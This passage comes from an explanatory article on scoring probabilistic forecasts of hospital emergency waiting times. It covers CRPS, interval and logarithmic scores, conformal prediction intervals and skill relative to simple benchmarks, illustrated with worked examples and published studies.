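If a patient in busy hours waits 104 minutes, the correct forecast for those hours (m = 120) has a CRPS of 24.9 minutes.

Other models produce a set of simulated waits. These are usually put into the second formula by averaging |X − X′| over all n² pairs of the n waits. That includes each wait paired with itself at zero distance, which makes the spread look too small. With five draws from an ideal forecast, the average CRPS comes out 20% too high. The "fair" version divides the sum of the distances by n(n − 1) instead of n². *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses it to compare rainfall forecasts with different numbers of simulations. In the five-wait example, the fair version gives 15.4 minutes instead of 21.2. It is the right score if the five waits are a sample representing a larger distribution,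 but if they are the hospital's whole forecast, the penalty is 21.2.

If the forecast consists of quantiles, the evaluator can double their pinball losses and take the average. Bracher and colleagues describe this as the weighted interval score, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 quantiles, but far fewer can be enough. For the exponential waits here, a forecaster who knows whether the hour is quiet or busy has an expected score of 38.5 minutes with quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, compared with an exact CRPS of 37.5. The levels should be evenly spaced, because extra quantiles near the ends give the extremes more weight.

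### The quiet and busy hours, scored

The figure of 37.5 follows from the exponential formula. If the forecast is right, the average wait is m and the average of F(y) is one half, so the expected CRPS is m − m + m/2 = m/2, which is 15 minutes in quiet hours and 60 in busy ones.

The second formula is easier to use for the pooled forecast, which ignores the state of the department. If a calibrated forecast is the same for everyone, its expected CRPS is half the average difference between two randomly chosen waits. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) state this result for ideal forecasts in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Two quiet-hour waits differ by 30 minutes on average, two busy-hour waits by 120, and one of each by 102. The overall average is ¼ × 30 + ¼ × 120 + ½ × 102 = 88.5 minutes, so the expected CRPS is 44.25.

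The 80% interval scores give the same ranking:

| Forecast | Average width | Penalty for waits below the interval | Penalty for waits above it | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 189 | 3 | 119 | 311 |
| Using the state | 165 | 4 | 75 | 244 |

The forecast that uses the state wins on both scores.

The CRPS also rewards forecasters for stating their uncertainty. A forecaster who knew how busy the department was but announced only the median wait would have an expected CRPS of 52 minutes. That is worse than the score of the pooled distribution, which does not depend on how busy the department is.

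These are exact long-run averages. With real data, an evaluator should score all the forecasts on the same patients, since patients whose waits are easier to predict would lower any forecast's penalty. Small differences in score can also arise by chance. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, but Bracher and colleagues warn that no version is widely accepted for forecasts that are linked across places or series. Emergency waits overlap, so a sensible precaution is to average the difference in scores over each day and treat days, rather than patients, as the observations.

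### When proper scores disagree

Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. No real forecast is exactly right, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, even with infinite data.

A third forecaster shows how easily this happens. It can tell quiet hours from busy ones but is too optimistic, predicting half the true mean wait for each. Its forecasts are exponential, with a mean of 15 minutes for quiet hours and 60 minutes for busy ones.

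| Forecast | CRPS (minutes) | 80% interval score (minutes) | Logarithmic score | CRPS of log waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the state correctly | 37.50 | 244 | 5.09 | 0.693 |
| Pooled | 44.25 | 311 | 5.27 | 0.805 |
| Optimistic | 43.75 | 321 | 5.40 | 0.811 |

All four scores rank the correct forecast first. The CRPS in minutes puts the optimistic forecast second, narrowly ahead of the pooled one, while the other three scores put the pooled forecast second. More data would not change these rankings.

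Defenders of proper scores reply that the score should reflect what the forecast is for. Suppose the hospital quotes each patient a single waiting time, and each minute of treatment being late is four times as bad as each minute of it being early. The best time to quote is then the 80% quantile, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the right score is the pinball loss at 80%. The optimistic forecast has a slightly lower loss than the pooled forecast, 30.6 against 31.3. If lateness is nine times as bad, the 90% quantile is best, and the pooled forecast has the lower pinball loss at that level, 23.8 against 24.9.

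This is a good answer, but it makes the ranking depend partly on a judgement about patients. The hospital should make that judgement before it sees the results. Otherwise, someone who prefers one forecast can look for a proper score that favors it.

A hospital that cares mainly about long waits can also give longer thresholds more weight in the CRPS. If it counts only thresholds of two hours or more, the expected penalties are 18.3 for the correct forecast, 20.2 for the pooled one and 20.6 for the optimistic one. The weights must depend on the threshold, not the outcome. Scoring only the patients who waited more than two hours would be improper, because it would reward a forecaster who predicted a long wait for everybody.

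### Whether long waits count too much

Busy hours have half the patients but account for 80% of the correct forecast's total CRPS. Halving the forecast mean only in busy hours would raise the average CRPS by 5 minutes, compared with 1.25 minutes if it were halved only in quiet hours. A model could therefore forecast poorly for much of the day and still rank first because it does well on Monday nights.

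Bosse and colleagues recommend that evaluators also compute the CRPS on the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. The score then measures relative error, so predicting half the true wait is equally bad at any hour. In the example, the correct forecast has an expected score of 0.693 in both quiet and busy hours. When Bosse and colleagues used this method to score seven models that predicted COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, the average rankings changed considerably, although the combined forecast from all the teams stayed first.

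Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, rather than of the forecasts and waits before computing it, makes the score improper. When Bosse and colleagues tried this on simulated data, overconfident models scored best. Waits of zero minutes are also a problem because zero has no logarithm. Adding one minute to every forecast and every wait solves this and makes little difference to waits of more than about five minutes.

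For waiting times, though, there is a good case for using the ordinary scale as the main one. On the log scale, telling a patient five minutes when the wait is ten is as bad as telling them two hours when it is four hours, but few patients would consider those errors equally bad. The log scale is more useful for checking whether the winning forecast also does well when waits are short.

### How harshly to treat surprises

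The logarithmic score is infinite if a forecast gave no probability to what happened. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) includes a real set of solar flare forecasts with an infinite average penalty. A forecast made only of recent waits would also get an infinite penalty as soon as a patient waited longer than all of them. Organisers of a US influenza forecasting contest capped the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues note that a cap makes the score improper.

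The problem is milder in the sea-level pressure forecasts. Optimizing the logarithmic score gave the largest spread factor, 2.41, compared with 1.62 for the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to some cases where the five computer runs nearly agreed but were wrong.

The CRPS penalizes extreme errors less severely. Once a wait is far above the forecast's likely range, each extra minute adds only about one minute to the penalty. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), a study of economic forecasts, prefers the CRPS for this reason and because it rewards near misses. But *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns that it can be too lenient towards extreme errors.

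Bracher and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed. The first has a mean of 60 and a 95% quantile of 118. The second has a mean of 80, a 95% quantile of 128 and less spread. If the actual number is 190, the first forecast gets the better logarithmic score, because its longer tail made 190 slightly more probable. The second gets the better weighted interval score, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that had planned with the second forecast would have been better prepared. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more suitable if a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

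The logarithmic score also requires care because hospitals record waits in whole minutes. A forecaster can put a very narrow, very high spike of density on each whole minute and get an excellent score without knowing anything more about the patient. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probability of each recorded minute instead of the density solves it. The CRPS doesn't have this problem, and it also works for forecasts that consist of a few recent waits, so it is the better default for a hospital.

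No proper score is reliable for the far tail, the rarest and longest waits. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with a very different tail and almost the same expected score. A hospital worried about 12-hour waits should also compare how many it predicted with how many occurred.

### Finding the fault behind a score

The optimistic and pooled forecasts have almost the same CRPS, 43.75 and 44.25, but they need different repairs. The average CRPS can be split into three parts that show this:

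average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Uncertainty* is the average score of a forecast that gives everyone the overall distribution of waits, so it measures how hard the waits are to predict. *Miscalibration* is how much recalibrating the forecasts would lower their average score. *Discrimination* is how much better the recalibrated forecasts would score than the overall distribution.

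| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the state correctly | 0 | 6.75 | 44.25 | 37.50 |
| Pooled | 0 | 0 | 44.25 | 44.25 |
| Optimistic | 6.25 | 6.75 | 44.25 | 43.75 |

The optimistic forecaster only needs to double every predicted wait to match the correct forecast. The pooled forecast is already calibrated, so its forecaster can improve it only by finding out how busy the department is. If the hospital is willing to recalibrate, the optimistic forecast is the better starting point, regardless of its current interval score.

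In the example we know the true distributions, but with real data we have to estimate them. An obvious method is to group patients with identical forecasts and see how long they waited. This fails if every patient has a different forecast, because each group contains one patient and the "recalibrated" forecast is that patient's actual wait. All of the CRPS then counts as miscalibration.

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, avoid this by assuming that patients with longer forecast waits should also get longer recalibrated waits. A forecast counts as longer than another if it gives a higher chance of exceeding any given threshold. Their method finds the recalibrated distributions with the lowest average CRPS that respect this order. Many pairs of forecasts may have no order, for example if one gives a higher chance of both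 very short and very long waits. If few pairs can be ordered, the method again fits the outcomes too closely. Arnold and colleagues suggest ignoring the extreme tails, where forecast distributions often cross.

The size of each part depends on the method used to estimate it. For one-day-ahead rain forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, with an average CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 1.21, Arnold and colleagues estimate miscalibration at 0.34. Three older methods that also avoid the one-patient problem give 0.18, 0.16 and 0.08. Such estimates are therefore more useful for comparing forecasts under the same method than as exact amounts. Evaluators still need a PIT histogram to see the direction of a bias.

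*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) objects more broadly that scores for individual quantities are "not generally fit" for evaluating experts. It rescales the CRPS so that an accurate expert's scores follow a known distribution, which makes it possible to test whether an expert's stated probabilities are believable. Jordan and colleagues similarly present proper scores as tools for comparing forecasts and leave the question of whether any one forecast fits the data to separate checks.

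The distinction matters for a hospital that publishes its intervals. The optimistic forecast has a lower CRPS than the pooled one, but its 80% intervals cover only 63% of waits. The lower CRPS does not help a patient who relies on the stated 80%.

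## The case for intervals with guaranteed coverage

Anyone with a record of the optimistic forecaster's past errors could have widened its 80% intervals until they covered 80% of waits. Conformal prediction is a rule for making this kind of adjustment and, under one assumption, it guarantees 80% coverage on average. Its supporters want coverage built into forecasts so that a patient can rely on a stated 80% before anyone has evaluated the new forecasts.

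### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest version starts with any model that predicts each wait as a single number. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* sets out the steps for ambulance journeys, and they are the same for waits. Here a hospital wants 80% intervals:

1. Hold out n past patients whom the model has never used. They form the *calibration set*. In this example n = 9.
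2. Forecast each of their waits and record the size of the error in minutes.
3. Sort the errors: 3, 8, 12, 17, 22, 30, 41, 55, 90.
4. Take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the nominal level. For 80% the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is 55 minutes.
5. Add the margin to each new forecast and subtract it. A patient with a forecast of 100 minutes gets an interval of 45 to 155.

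The rule uses n + 1 because it counts the new patient's error, which will be the tenth. If the order of the errors carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, as in a rank histogram. It then has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which puts it within the margin.

For a 90% interval, the required rank is 9 and the margin grows to 90 minutes. For 95%, the rank rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration patients.

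### What the guarantee covers

If C is the interval for a new patient and Y is the patient's wait, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(Y is in C) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

*Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* uses this two-sided form. The lower limit holds even when some errors are equal, but the upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal, which waits recorded in whole minutes can easily violate.

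The guarantee assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration patients and the new patient have the same joint probability distribution in whatever order they are listed. Patients drawn independently from one unchanging population meet this condition. The guarantee holds for any distribution of waits and any model, although the margin will be wide if the model is bad.

The guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new patients. Once the hospital has fixed its margin at 55 minutes, the true coverage may be above or below 80%. With nine independent calibration patients, the true coverage has about a 20% chance of being below 70%. With 1,000, it will usually be between 77.5% and 82.5%. A hospital with years of records can therefore make this source of error small.

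### Margins for different patients

When some waits are harder to predict than others, a single margin is too wide for the easier ones and too narrow for the harder ones. If a model correctly predicts the mean waits in the example department (30 minutes in quiet hours and 120 in busy ones), the 80% margin for all patients together is 92 minutes. The interval is 0 to 122 minutes in quiet hours, where it covers 98% of waits, and 28 to 212 minutes in busy hours, where it covers 62%.

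*Mondrian* conformal prediction sets a separate margin for each group. Here the margins are 28 minutes in quiet hours and 113 minutes in busy ones, and coverage is 80% in both. The average interval width falls from 152 minutes to 141. The guarantee now holds within each group, provided that the group's patients are exchangeable. But the hospital has to choose the groups, and each one needs enough calibration patients.

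Even then, 14% of waits exceed the upper end of the interval and only 6% fall below the lower end, because waits are skewed but the margin is symmetric. A hospital that wants to promise an upper limit should calibrate that limit separately, by ranking the signed errors (actual wait minus forecast).

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, let the interval's width vary from patient to patient. A model first forecasts a lower quantile l and an upper quantile u. The error for a calibration patient is the larger of l − y and y − u, where y is the actual wait. It is positive if the wait fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. The forecaster takes the error with the required rank and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

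This method can correct the optimistic forecaster's intervals, which ran from 2 to 35 minutes in quiet hours and from 6 to 138 in busy ones. It extends each interval by 24 minutes at both ends, stopping at zero, which gives 0 to 59 and 0 to 162. Overall coverage rises from 63% to 80%, but it is 86% in quiet hours and 74% in busy ones. The forecaster had halved every mean, so the busy-hour intervals needed a larger correction in minutes. Calibrating on the logarithms of the waits would give 80% coverage in both groups, because it applies the same percentage correction to every interval.

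### From intervals to whole distributions

A *conformal predictive system* uses signed errors to build a whole distribution. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes the split version, in which the forecaster adds each past error to the new forecast and treats each sum as a possible wait. If the nine errors above were −41, −30, −17, −8, 3, 12, 22, 55 and 90 minutes, a forecast of 100 minutes would give possible waits of 59, 70, 83, 92, 103, 112, 122, 155 and 190 minutes.

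Suppose six of nine calibration waits are under two hours. The system puts the chance of a wait under two hours between 6/10 and 7/10. The gap is 1/10 because the tenth wait, the one being forecast, is unknown. With 1,000 calibration patients, the gap would be about a tenth of a percentage point. Choosing a point in the gap at random gives PIT values that are exactly uniform under exchangeability, so their histogram is guaranteed to be flat on average.

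But a flat histogram is a weak standard, as the pooled forecast for quiet and busy hours showed. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) develops two systems with stronger guarantees. *Conformal binning* groups patients with similar predictions and uses the outcomes in each group as the forecast distribution. *Conformal isotonic distributional regression* (conformal IDR) fits distributions that shift towards longer waits as the prediction rises. Its calibration guarantee holds even if the true distributions don't shift this way.

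Each system produces a band of distributions guaranteed to contain a calibrated one, which is useful only if the band is thin. For conformal IDR, the general upper bound on the expected thickness is 14n^(−1/6). This bound is above 1, and so uninformative for a probability, until n exceeds about 7.5 million. But when Allen and colleagues forecast 77,312 stays in intensive care, the thickness was generally close to zero, and only 54 stays had a band that ran from 0 to 1.

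### Evidence from stays, journeys and deliveries

Those intensive-care stays came from 18 Swiss units. They are lengths of stay rather than waiting times, but both are durations in hospital. For each unit, Allen and colleagues kept the latest quarter of stays for testing. They used a random two thirds of the earlier stays to fit a regression on measures such as illness severity and age, and the remaining third for calibration.

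All four conformal methods had close to nominal coverage overall, even though the test patients came later than the calibration patients. The standard predictive system, which adds the same errors to every prediction, covered too many of the stays it predicted to be short and too few of those it predicted to be long. The other three methods, conformal binning, conformal IDR and conformalised quantile regression, had roughly the right coverage across the range of predictions. Their interval scores were almost the same, and clearly better than the standard system's.

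*Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for lengths of stay in American hospitals. With a coverage target of 95%, intervals of uniform width covered 96.2% to 99.7% of stays in the four easier groups and 81.7% in the hardest. Intervals that widened when the model was less certain covered 90.9% of stays in the hardest group.

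Two other sets of results include both coverage and width for 90% intervals. One is for ambulance travel times in Skåne, in southern Sweden. The other is from the 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, who forecast how many days before or after the promised date an online order would arrive. Neither outcome is a hospital waiting time.

| Outcome | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance travel time | One margin for all trips | 89.1% | 17.6 minutes |
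| Ambulance travel time | Separate margins by priority | 89.0% | 17.6 minutes |
| Ambulance travel time | Conformalised quantile regression | 90.5% | 20.8 minutes |
| Ambulance travel time | Quantile regression, no conformal step | 89.7% | 20.4 minutes |
| Days early or late | Predictive system, all errors together | 90.7% | 3.37 days |
| Days early or late | Predictive system, errors grouped by prediction | 91.5% | 3.00 days |
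| Days early or late | Quantile forest, no conformal step | 92.3% | 2.59 days |

The ambulance study used 20,738 trips from 2020 and 2021, with 70% used to build the models, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. With a single margin for all trips, coverage was only about 83% for the longest quarter of trips by distance. Separate margins for emergency, urgent and routine trips didn't help, because the errors grew with distance and the groups were based on priority. Conformalised quantile regression kept coverage between 88.9% and 91.6% in every distance quarter.

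Quantile regression alone covered 89.7% of trips overall. The conformal step added less than a percentage point of coverage and widened the intervals by 0.4 minutes. Most of the adaptation to distance must have come from the quantile model, since the conformal correction is the same for every trip.

The ambulance test was also fairly easy. For the repeat tests, the researchers divided the trips at random, so calibration and test trips came from the same weeks and conditions had little chance to change between them. They also removed trips with implausible average speeds, which nobody can identify until the trip is over, so a dispatcher can't know whether the guarantee applies to the next journey.

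The order study tested its forecasts on the last two months of more than five million orders, which is closer to how a hospital would use forecasts. Both predictive systems still reached their nominal coverage. The quantile forest covered more orders with narrower intervals, even though its coverage isn't guaranteed. The grouped predictive system had the better CRPS, 0.451 days compared with 0.502.

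The forest's individual quantiles also missed their nominal levels by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the grouped system. Part of that gap may be an artefact of the measure, which counts only deliveries strictly earlier than the quantile. Because deliveries are recorded in whole days, this penalises a model whose quantiles often fall exactly on a whole day.

A classifier with no conformal guarantee had the lowest CRPS in the study, 0.413 days, but its 80% intervals covered only 62% of orders. A company choosing by this proper score would have picked a forecast that it should not use to promise delivery windows, at least without further calibration.

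*Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reuses these forecasting results, so it isn't independent evidence on coverage. It adds a simulation in which a retailer uses each forecast to choose warehouses and carriers for 38,416 orders. The grouped predictive system lowered the average total cost by 6.7% compared with the retailer's original forecast. A related method merges several calibrated forecasts and loses its formal guarantee as a result, yet it lowered the average total cost by 7.1%. The guarantee therefore can't be the whole reason for the savings.

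### The nearest case to a hospital wait

A search of research databases and the web found no study that applied conformal prediction to individual patients' waits in hospital, though one may exist. *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal intervals to predict how many patients arrive each hour, not how long they wait.

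The closest case is ERstat, a Canadian website that estimates the current wait to see a doctor at emergency departments. Of the 731 departments it tracks, 238 publish their waits. For the other 493, it uses a quantile model trained on the hospitals that publish, then widens the intervals with Mondrian conformal prediction, grouping hospitals by region and how rural they are. The target coverage is 80%, and the site reports about 83% on held-out hospitals.

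That figure measures coverage of the wait a hospital *published*, which can differ a lot from the wait a patient had. According to ERstat, visitors who reported their own waits had waited about 50% longer than the posted figure. The held-out hospitals also all publish their waits, and hospitals that don't may differ from them. ERstat uses a classifier to identify hospitals unlike those in its data and gives no prediction for about 17% of the departments that don't publish.

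In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, Tu and Giesecke (2026) study forecasts for one unit that rely on the errors of others, such as forecasts of Tokyo share prices calibrated on American ones. The chance of a miss can exceed the stated level by an amount that depends on how much the units differ. They prove that without an assumption about how the units are related, the data available before the outcome can't show whether that amount is zero or as large as possible. For a hospital that publishes nothing, 83% coverage elsewhere is encouraging but guarantees very little.

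### Why queues break the assumption

Even within one hospital, patients aren't exchangeable, because their waits cluster. *Real-Time Prediction of Delay Distribution in Service Systems using Mixture Density Networks* (2019) shows how informative the order of waits can be. In its simulated queue, the forecast distribution for a new customer depended strongly on how long the last customer to enter service had waited. The new customer was likely to wait even longer, because such delays mostly occurred while the queue was growing.

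Conformal intervals can still be useful. If the calibration set covers a whole year and the next year is similar, average coverage should be close to nominal, as it was in the Swiss units. But the hospital loses the exact guarantee and any protection when conditions change.

In the example department, the single margin of 92 minutes covered 80% of waits when half the patients arrived in busy hours. If the share arriving in busy hours rises to 80% in winter, coverage falls to 69%. The separate margins for quiet and busy hours would keep coverage at 80%, because only the mix of patients has changed. But if the average wait in busy hours rises from 120 minutes to 150, the same busy-hour interval covers only 74% of waits in those hours.

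Even with exchangeability, the guarantee is only an average over patients. A patient with chest pain on a Saturday night may reasonably want to know the coverage for patients in the same position. Mondrian calibration can provide guarantees for a few large groups, but it has too little data when the groups are small. No method can give a useful guarantee for every possible combination of patient characteristics without further assumptions about the waits.

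### Coverage without a useful forecast

The guarantee also places no limit on the width of the intervals. A model could predict a wait of zero minutes for everybody. Its errors would then equal the waits, so its 80% margin in the example department would be 116 minutes, the time within which 80% of all patients start treatment. Every patient would get an interval of 0 to 116 minutes, with the same guarantee as a model that accounts for how busy the department is. These intervals would cover 98% of waits in quiet hours and 62% in busy ones.

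The interval score reveals the problem, because it is worse for these intervals (347 minutes) than for the correct 80% intervals (244 minutes). Average width wouldn't reveal it, because these intervals average 116 minutes and the correct ones average 165. Ye and colleagues make the same point about decisions in their 2026 paper, with an example in which a forecast is exactly calibrated on average but its error for a particular order can be arbitrarily large.

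Supporters of conformal prediction can accept all of this, since the method was meant to correct forecasts, not to choose between them. The sensible order is to pick the model with a proper score, correct its intervals with a conformal step, then compare the scores of the corrected versions. The evidence from journeys and stays also suggests that the model should vary its interval widths before the conformal step, because that step can fix average coverage but the model has to identify which patients are hard to predict.

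### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

When conditions change, the hospital can also change its margins. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, treats the miss rate used to set the intervals as a dial. After each outcome the forecaster updates it:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the wait fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. With a coverage target of 80% (α = 0.2) and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.200 to 0.192, which widens the next interval. A hit would instead raise it to 0.202. Four hits cancel one miss, so the rate stays level only when one wait in five is a miss.

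This guarantees that the share of misses approaches α over a long enough run, whatever the data look like, even if they are not exchangeable. Like the earlier guarantee, it holds only on average, but here the average is over time. A forecaster could meet it with useless intervals, because the interval becomes infinitely wide if the working rate falls below 0 and empty if it rises above 1.

The rule needs to know each outcome before the next forecast, which is impossible when patients wait for hours. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the case in which every outcome arrives τ forecasts late. They treat the sequence as τ separate, interleaved sequences that each follow the ordinary rule. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from the target by at most

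τ × (0.8/γ + 1) / T

At ten arrivals an hour, a three-hour delay means τ = 30. With γ = 0.01, coverage is then guaranteed to be within 2.8 percentage points of the target over a year of 87,600 patients, but only within 33 points over a month. Without the delay, the monthly limit would be about one point. A guarantee of 80% give or take 33 points is of no use to a hospital manager, although these limits are worst cases and actual coverage may be much closer to the target.

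El Halabi and Brandt argue that the delay matters mainly relative to how long errors stay correlated. If the correlation between a department's errors halves every hour, for example, only an eighth remains after three hours, so feedback delayed that long contains little information about the patients now arriving. In their simulations, the ratio of the delay to this correlation time explained performance well when the errors drifted gradually, and less well when their spread varied or conditions switched between states.

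Emergency departments have a harder problem because the delay before each wait is known varies. It equals the wait itself, so the hospital learns the shortest waits first. If the example department turns busy at 18:00 but keeps quoting the quiet-hour interval of 3 to 69 minutes, that interval covers only 41% of waits. At 19:00, the hospital knows the waits of only those 18:00 arrivals who started treatment within an hour, and 93% of these waits are inside the interval. An adaptive method that used them would narrow the intervals when they needed to be wider.

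The hospital can partly correct this by recording a miss as soon as a patient has waited more than 69 minutes, without knowing when treatment will start. If it also holds back the results for each group of arrivals until everyone's upper limit has passed, short waits are no longer counted before long ones. However, this would delay feedback further. The correct upper limit for busy hours is 276 minutes, so feedback would take more than four and a half hours at the times when it matters most.

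Some waiting times are never observed because patients leave before treatment. These patients have often already waited a long time, so a hospital that excludes them will probably overstate its coverage. Tu and Giesecke show that coverage among unobserved cases can't be determined from the observed ones, and their long-run guarantee requires outcomes to be missing completely at random. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) develops intervals for partly observed durations, under its own assumptions.

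## How far forecasts improve on a rolling average

An average CRPS of 25 minutes is little reason to build a new forecast if a rolling average would have scored 26. *Skill* compares the two scores on the same patients:

skill = 1 − (forecast's average score ÷ benchmark's average score)

In the example with quiet and busy hours, the forecast that uses the state of the department has a skill of 15% relative to the pooled one (37.5 minutes against 44.25). Zero skill means a forecast is no better than the benchmark, and negative skill means it is worse. Because skill is a ratio, a mediocre forecast can have high skill if the benchmark is poor.

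### Simple forecasts to beat

The usual benchmarks for waiting times need little more than recent records:

- *Four-hour:* the waits observed in the last four hours.
- *p-hour:* the waits from the last p hours, with p chosen from past data.
- *Same-hour:* the waits of patients who arrived at the same hour on each of the last q days. This follows the daily pattern but ignores today's queue.
- *Last patient:* the wait of the last patient to start treatment.
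- *Queue length:* the number of treatment starts still needed, multiplied by the average time between starts. With nine people ahead and a start every 10 minutes, a new patient's forecast is 100 minutes.

Queueing theorists call rules based on past waits "delay-history" predictors, as opposed to "queue-length" predictors (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Waiting Times for Medical Tasks in a Pediatric Hospital*).

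A fair comparison with a probabilistic forecast needs a distribution from each benchmark. For the first three, the forecaster can treat the waits in the window as equally likely. For the last-patient rule, the forecaster can add the rule's past errors to each new prediction, as conformal predictive systems do. The queue-length rule gives a distribution directly if treatments start at random at a steady average rate and patients start in order of arrival. The wait with nine people ahead is then the sum of ten exponential gaps averaging 10 minutes each. Its standard deviation is 10 × √10, or about 32 minutes, and its 90% interval runs from 54 to 157 minutes. In an emergency department the real spread is probably wider, because urgent patients go ahead of others.

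### The Oxford comparison

Arora and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had forecast the whole distribution of emergency waits. They studied 334,635 low-acuity patients, meaning those in the "minor injury" and "major injury" categories. They left out patients who needed urgent care or resuscitation, because doctors prioritize them on arrival. All the scores below come from the 2018 test period.

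Their model is a *quantile regression forest*, a large collection of decision trees that each sort past patients into small groups with a series of questions, such as whether more than 20 people were waiting when the patient registered. The trees differ because each is built from a random sample of patients, with each question chosen from a random subset of the inputs. A new patient lands in one group per tree, and the past patients in that group equally share a weight of 1. These weights are then averaged across the trees. With two trees, if John lands with five past patients in one and four in the other, a past patient in both groups gets an average weight of (1/5 + 1/4) ÷ 2 = 0.225. The forecast chance of a wait of at most t minutes is the total weight of the past patients who waited no longer than t.

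The study also included two tougher benchmarks that use the same inputs as the forest. Quantile regression fits a separate linear equation for each of 11 quantiles. The k-nearest-neighbour method uses the waits of the k most similar past patients.

| Forecast | CRPS from registration (minutes) | Forest's skill | CRPS from assessment (minutes) | Forest's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour on previous days | 34.4 | 28% | 34.2 | 35% |
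| Last four hours | 31.7 | 22% | 29.8 | 25% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 31.3 | 21% | 29.2 | 23% |
| Last p hours | 28.0 | 12% | 26.3 | 15% |
| Quantile regression | 25.5 | 3% | 24.3 | 8% |
| Quantile regression forest | 24.7 | – | 22.4 | – |

For the wait from registration, the forest's skill falls from 22% to 12% to 3% as the benchmark changes from a four-hour average to a p-hour average to quantile regression. A hospital that already posts a four-hour average could expect the forest to improve on it by about 22%, but it could get more than half of that gain just by choosing a better window. Of the forest's 7.0-minute improvement over the four-hour average, 3.7 minutes come from changing the window, 2.5 from adding the other inputs through quantile regression, and 0.8 from replacing the regression with a forest.

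In a 2020 draft, Arora and colleagues reported gains of more than 10% over the best rolling average and more than 20% over the four-hour one. The final text mentions only the larger gain, though its table includes the scores for both averages. It does call the improvement over quantile regression "relatively modest".

Even the last 0.8 minutes may overstate what the forest adds. To turn 11 quantiles into a full distribution, the researchers drew straight lines between them and used the longest wait in the 2014–2017 data as the upper limit. That wait could have been close to 14 hours, the study's cut-off, in which case the regression forecasts would spread their top 5% of probability evenly from the 95% quantile to almost 14 hours, even though hardly any waits are that long. If the 95% quantile is typically about three and a half hours, a rough calculation suggests that this adds 0.3 to 0.4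 minutes to their CRPS, nearly half of the gap. A better-shaped upper tail would remove most of that increase.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores, 24.5 to 24.9 and 25.3 to 25.7, don't overlap. The intervals would probably be wider if they allowed for the clustering of waits, but both methods forecast waits for the same patients, and the forest also came first at a second hospital, the Horton General in Banbury. Forecast errors there were about 20% smaller than in Oxford, but that doesn't show that the forecasts were more skilful, since waits at the Horton may be easier to predict.

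More data doesn't guarantee skill either. The k-nearest-neighbour method used all the forest's inputs, yet its skill relative to the p-hour average was −12%, possibly because it gave each category of input equal weight when measuring similarity. A patient's age and sex therefore counted as much as all the information about the queue.

### What the benchmark's distribution is worth

In the Oxford results, the forest's measured skill also depends heavily on whether the benchmark has a distribution. The median alone had a mean absolute error, and so a CRPS, of 42.5 minutes for the four-hour window and 34.9 for the forest. Comparing the forest's full distribution (24.7) with the four-hour median (42.5) would give a skill of 42%, instead of the 22% found when both have full distributions.

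The forest's median scored worse than the full distribution of waits from the last four hours (34.9 against 31.7), and much worse than the distribution from the last p hours (28.0). By this measure, a hospital that publishes only one number could gain more from showing the spread of recent waits than from buying a better model but still publishing one number.

An even simpler benchmark, which the study didn't include, would give every patient the same calibrated distribution all year, like the pooled forecast. If the Oxford waits follow a gamma distribution (a common right-skewed curve) with the observed mean and standard deviation, this benchmark's expected CRPS is about 34 minutes. On this estimate, the same-hour benchmark was no better than this single forecast, and the four-hour average was only about 7% better. The forest's skill relative to the single forecast would be 28%.

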